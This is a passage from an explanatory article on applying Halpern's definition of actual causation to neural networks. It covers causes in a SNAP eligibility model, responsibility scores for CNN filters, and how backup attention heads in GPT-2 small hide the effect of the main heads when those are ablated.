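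The 2015 definition allows holding every other feature at its actual value as a contingency. Any set found by assuming independence changes the label under that contingency, so it also meets the main condition, AC2, in the linked model. If it is not an actual cause there, the only possible reason is that a smaller set inside it is one. The same argument applies to the random models, where the researchers labelled 74.3% of the independent causes valid but not minimal and another 5.0% spurious. Under the definition they adopted, both groups fail only the minimality condition.

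The 14.9% figure is still useful because it measures how often the change would fail for a household to which the regulations apply. If we change "has an elderly member" to no and hold "elderly or disabled" at yes, we may describe a household that can't exist. The network never saw such a record in training, so its answer is about as reliable as an image classifier's label for a mostly masked photograph. The 2015 definition also allows such combinations. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that a cause may name a derived feature such as "eligible", which a caseworker could not change without changing the facts behind it. One can restrict the search to causes made up of the ten basic facts, but the contingencies may still hold derived features fixed.

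The network was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 60.3% for always predicting "no error". Strobel and colleagues reply that this doesn't affect a comparison of search methods. That is true, but it makes the causes of the network's decisions less interesting to a reviewer.

### What the exact method requires

The algorithm works only with yes-or-no variables, so each feature has one alternative value and the list of candidates is finite. For income in dollars, someone would have to decide which changes to allow and what counts as a minimal one. One can split income into "high" and "not high", but the causes may then depend on where the line falls. The causes also depend on what counts as the same outcome, such as a score of at least 0.5 or a score within 0.3 of the original.

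Strobel and colleagues assume that the causal model is correct, whether an expert supplies it or it is learned from data. SNAP is close to the best case because its rules are written down, but even there their model leaves out deductions, state waivers and special kinds of household, so its eligibility results can differ from a caseworker's. No such written rules exist for the links between income, expenses and cashflow. The guarantee of finding every cause applies only to the model supplied, and a missing or reversed arrow could change the list of causes without any sign of the error in the output.

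## Filters and attention heads: causes inside the network

Strobel and colleagues had to assume that their equations for income, expenses and cashflow were right. A neural network's equations are known, because its program computes every internal value as a fixed function of values in earlier layers. Anyone who has the weights can therefore override one value, rerun the rest of the network and see the exact effect.

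The causal model also has many layers, so contingencies can matter, unlike in a depth-2 model. An earlier part can affect a later one, and there may be preemption, where the later part takes over the earlier part's function if the earlier part is missing.

Testing whether a part of the network is a cause requires choosing what to change its output to. The 2015 definition allows any other value. But a part's output is a list of numbers, and extreme enough numbers would push almost any network towards a different answer. Taken literally, the definition would therefore count nearly every part as a cause. To avoid this, researchers usually allow only one alternative: zero, the part's average output, or its output on a second, similar input. "Removing" a part means making one of these replacements. The choice of replacement can change the result, as it can with masking values for pictures.

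### Responsibility for filters

*Causal Explanation of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Debbi, 2021) is an early application, now mainly of historical interest. A filter is a small pattern of weights that a convolutional network slides across a picture, and its output shows where the picture matches the pattern. Debbi's method, CexCNN, treats filters as possible causes of the network's decision and measures the importance of each through counterfactual reasoning. According to *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), it first gives each filter a degree of responsibility, which serves as the filter's weight for the label. It then projects these weights back onto the picture to give each region a degree of blame, and returns the regions with the most blame.

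Debbi's method scores a location in an image, whereas Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame applies to a person. Debbi tested the method on several networks and datasets, both to locate the important part of an image and to shrink a network by deleting its less important filters. The method requires access to the inside of the network, while ReX needs only the network's outputs.

*CausAdv* (2024) also treats filters as actual causes, to detect adversarial images. It removes one filter at a time from the last convolutional layer, leaves the others unchanged, and counts the filter as causal if the probability of the predicted label falls. This is the but-for test with a graded outcome. Filters in the same layer don't feed into one another, so a model that contains only them and the output is again a depth-2 model. If two filters detect the same ear, removing either one alone may barely change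 the probability, but deleting every filter with a small effect could remove both and change the predicted label.

### Why one part at a time is not enough

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argued that research on network internals in general can miss redundant causes. Suppose two neurons each raise a third almost to its maximum. Removing either one has little effect because the other keeps the third neuron's activation high, so a search that tests single neurons misses both. Mueller thinks such redundancy is much more common in networks than in everyday life. A layer has many units that act at once, and researchers can often delete large parts of a network without much loss of performance.

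Mueller argues that researchers can miss a redundant part even if it has a small effect, because they usually keep only the parts whose effect exceeds a threshold. Such small effects are plausible because networks compute continuous quantities. Accepting a few omissions is also unsafe, because the omissions would be biased if networks store some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others.

Mueller concedes, however, that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several parts contribute to the same output, their effects usually add up, so each can be detected. But researchers had already found preemption. Mueller writes that removing parts one at a time would find the main cause and miss only the backup. This is true only if the backup compensates partially, because when it takes over completely, removing the main cause doesn't change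 the output and the test misses both.

Testing every combination of parts would solve the problem but is impossible at this scale. Mueller suggests searching greedily over sets of parts, using more varied inputs, and activating parts where they are normally inactive as well as removing them where they are active.

Depth creates another problem, because a part of a network can affect a later part without affecting the output. In a similar example by Ned Hall, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he would also have survived without the boulder. Mueller examined a feature in the small language model Pythia 70M that helps to continue numbered lists. An earlier analysis had found nothing feeding into this feature, because it kept only parts that affected the output. When Mueller took the feature's own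 activity as the outcome, he found earlier features that detect single numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. Halpern's definition also allows this choice of outcome.

### Heads that take over

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads in 12 layers. A head copies information from earlier words in the prompt to later ones and adds its output to a running total that all later layers take as input. The output of a head in layer 10 can therefore depend on what a head in layer 9 added.

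*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the "name mover" heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. The study also found backup name movers, which normally don't copy the name but start to when the main name movers are removed.

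Researchers measure the model's preference by the margin, its raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three main heads lowers the average margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, and that the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68.

Language models other than GPT-2 small also compensate for removed parts. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might have taught a network to cope with missing parts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation on ordinary text in models of several families and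 sizes, but it was noisy and did not fully restore the removed head's effect.

*Causal Head Gating* (2025) scores heads by whether they help with a task, hinder it or make no difference, and repeats the scoring with different random seeds. It found that 84% of heads helped or hindered in at least one run, but few did so in every run. In most models, fewer than 5% of heads helped in every run on syntax and commonsense tasks, compared with up to 38% on mathematics. This suggests that many different sets of heads can do the same job, just as any of several patches of a starfish image can be enough for a network to label it a starfish.

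### A main head and a silent backup

Suppose that a model has only two relevant heads. Let $P$ be 1 if the prompt calls for "Mary", $M$ be 1 if the main head copies the name, $B$ be 1 if the backup does, and $Y$ be 1 if the model answers "Mary". The equations are

$$M = P, \qquad B = P \land \neg M, \qquad Y = M \lor B.$$

The backup is silent while the main head acts, as Billy's rock never hits an intact bottle when Suzy's gets there first.

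| | $M$ | $B$ | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Main head removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Main head removed, backup held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The main head is an actual cause under the 2015 definition, although removing one head at a time suggests that neither matters. The definition lets us hold the backup at its actual value, 0, while we remove the main head, and the answer then disappears. Like Suzy's throw, the main head has a degree of responsibility of 1 under the 2004 formula and 1/2 under the later one. The backup is not a cause, because removing it does not change the answer, whatever we hold fixed.

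Removing both heads would also give the last row, since removing a silent head leaves it silent. A search over pairs would therefore run the same experiment and identify the pair as the cause. Under the definition, only the main head is a cause, because the backup's output is the same as in the original run.

Which heads we need to consider depends on the question. We need the main head to explain why the model answered "Mary", but to predict what will happen if someone deletes it, we also need the backup head, even though the backup did not cause the answer.

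### Holding the backups still

Gong and colleagues ran an experiment on GPT-2 small like the one in the last row of the table. After removing the three main heads, they held the eight backup heads at the outputs they had in the intact model, and the margin fell by a further 0.57. The backup heads' response to the removal had therefore masked part of the main heads' effect.

By these average figures, though, the margin is still about 1.7, so the model still prefers "Mary". This contingency makes the three heads a cause of the outcome "the margin is at least 2", but not of "the model prefers Mary". Removing the heads without the contingency would not have brought the margin below 2.

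They mainly wanted to find backups nobody has listed. They prove that no score based only on how a single part behaves in the intact network can always tell a silent backup from an irrelevant part. Their method therefore measures the effect of removing each head, first with the main heads present and then without them, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. In the two-head example, the backup's effect grows from 0 to 1.

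A randomly chosen known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, instead of the three main heads, lowered the figure to 40%, so the method depends on removing the right heads, which someone has to identify in advance. The signal was much weaker across 12 tests on several mechanisms. The ranking agreed in direction with measured compensation in 11 of them, but the average agreement was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect.

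### Removing a head and restoring it

Researchers can also expose a main head by starting from a run in which the behaviour is missing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, paired each prompt with a version in which no name occurs twice. They replaced a head's output in the original run with its output from the second run, or restored its original output in the second run. Replacing the output of the name mover L9H9 lowered the margin by only 0.29, but restoring it raised the margin by 2.58. The first intervention tests whether the head is needed and the second whether it is enough, just as one can mask pixels in a photograph or uncover them on a blank background.

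They call the gap between the two numbers an interaction, because it measures how far a head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. L9H9 ranks first among the 144 heads when judged by restoring, but twelfth when judged by replacing. Restoring also underrates some heads. Those that detect the repeated name score almost nothing, because their output is useless until later heads act on it.

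The contingency test can find a cause that both of these tests miss. Suppose the main head works only together with a helper, and a backup takes over if either fails. Removing the main head changes nothing because of the backup, and restoring it alone does nothing because the helper is still missing. If we keep the backup switched off and remove the main head, the model no longer gives the answer.

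*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* also shows that the heads known as backups behave in different ways. Three of them have about the same effect whether or not the main heads are present, so they contribute all along rather than taking over. L10H2 fits the two-head example better, since its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 once the main heads are gone. A fifth head, L11H2, normally hurts the answer but helps when the main heads are gone.

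Removing more heads does not always do more damage, so the model, like the classifier that changed its label from ladybug to newt, is not monotonic. Removing the 26 heads that *Interpretability in the Wild* identified lowers the margin by 4.75, but removing all 144 lowers it by only 3.68, because without those 26 the other heads push the output towards the wrong name.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort the connections in a circuit, the part of a network that carries out a task, by both removing and restoring them. If a connection matters only when removed, they assign it to an AND gate, where every input is necessary. If it matters only when restored, they assign it to an OR gate, where any input is enough. If it matters both ways, its effect adds to the others. The active inputs of an OR gate are therefore one joint cause, like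 the lightning and the match, while those of an AND gate are separate causes.

Most existing methods only remove connections, so they find OR gates incompletely. If two connections are interchangeable, a greedy search discards the first one it tests, because removing it changes nothing, and then has to keep the second. Which one it keeps depends on the search order.

Chen and colleagues tested three search methods on GPT-2 small with three language tasks. Circuits found by both removing and restoring connections reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as circuits of the same size found by removing alone, but they varied less between random seeds, and taking them out of the model did more damage. On the "Mary" task, the OR gates almost always joined connections with the same function, while the AND gates usually joined connections with different functions. Sorting connections into classes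 assumes that the two searches return equally large circuits, since a larger circuit from one search would put some additive connections in the wrong class.

### Averaging over contingencies

Little work applies the formal definition to language models. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It replaces the outputs of a set of heads with those from a second prompt while holding some later heads at their actual values. Halpern's definition requires only that some contingency reveal the dependence, but the paper averages the effect over many randomly chosen contingencies.

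Urbaniak and colleagues had worked out the reasons for this change. One can estimate an average by sampling instead of searching through every contingency. They prove that, under certain conditions, their averaged score is positive exactly when something is an actual cause. But when only a few contingencies reveal a cause, averaging them with many that don't may hide it, or the sample may miss those few.

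In GPT-2 small, *Slaying the Hydra* scores the group of backup heads at 0.74 and the group of main heads at 0.14 when it leaves out contingencies. Averaging over contingencies reverses this misleading ranking, giving the main heads 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The backups' high score without contingencies fits the finding that several of them are active all along.

The same paper introduces JuntaLearner, which learns which sets of heads have the largest joint effect. It begins with large sets and moves to smaller ones, then ranks all the heads. The researchers tested it on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with five tasks each. They gave each ranking a score, with a maximum of 1, based on how much removing its top heads damages performance on the task, how specific that damage is to the task, and how well the top heads preserve performance when the others are replaced.

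| Method | Damage | Preservation | Specific damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| JuntaLearner, best setting for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Replacing one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is hardly better than replacing heads one at a time, although it took about 15 minutes on Llama instead of 97. The researchers chose the settings in the second row by their scores on each task, which inflates the results in that row.

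Contingencies contributed little to these results. The standard setting for each of the three models holds no heads fixed. Holding all eligible later heads fixed lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3, it made the damage more specific to the task but lowered the other two scores. Training on sets of heads instead of single heads gave the clearest gain.

This result is weaker evidence about contingencies than it seems, because the damage score is measured with every remaining head free to respond to the removal. A method therefore scores best by removing the backup heads along with the main ones, and a method that correctly named only the heads that had produced the answer would score badly. The scores are also averaged over many prompts, so they show which heads matter for a kind of sentence, while Halpern's definition concerns one answer to one prompt. Applying the definition fully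 would require taking a single prompt, finding a contingency under which removing a set of heads changes the answer, and checking that no smaller set would do.
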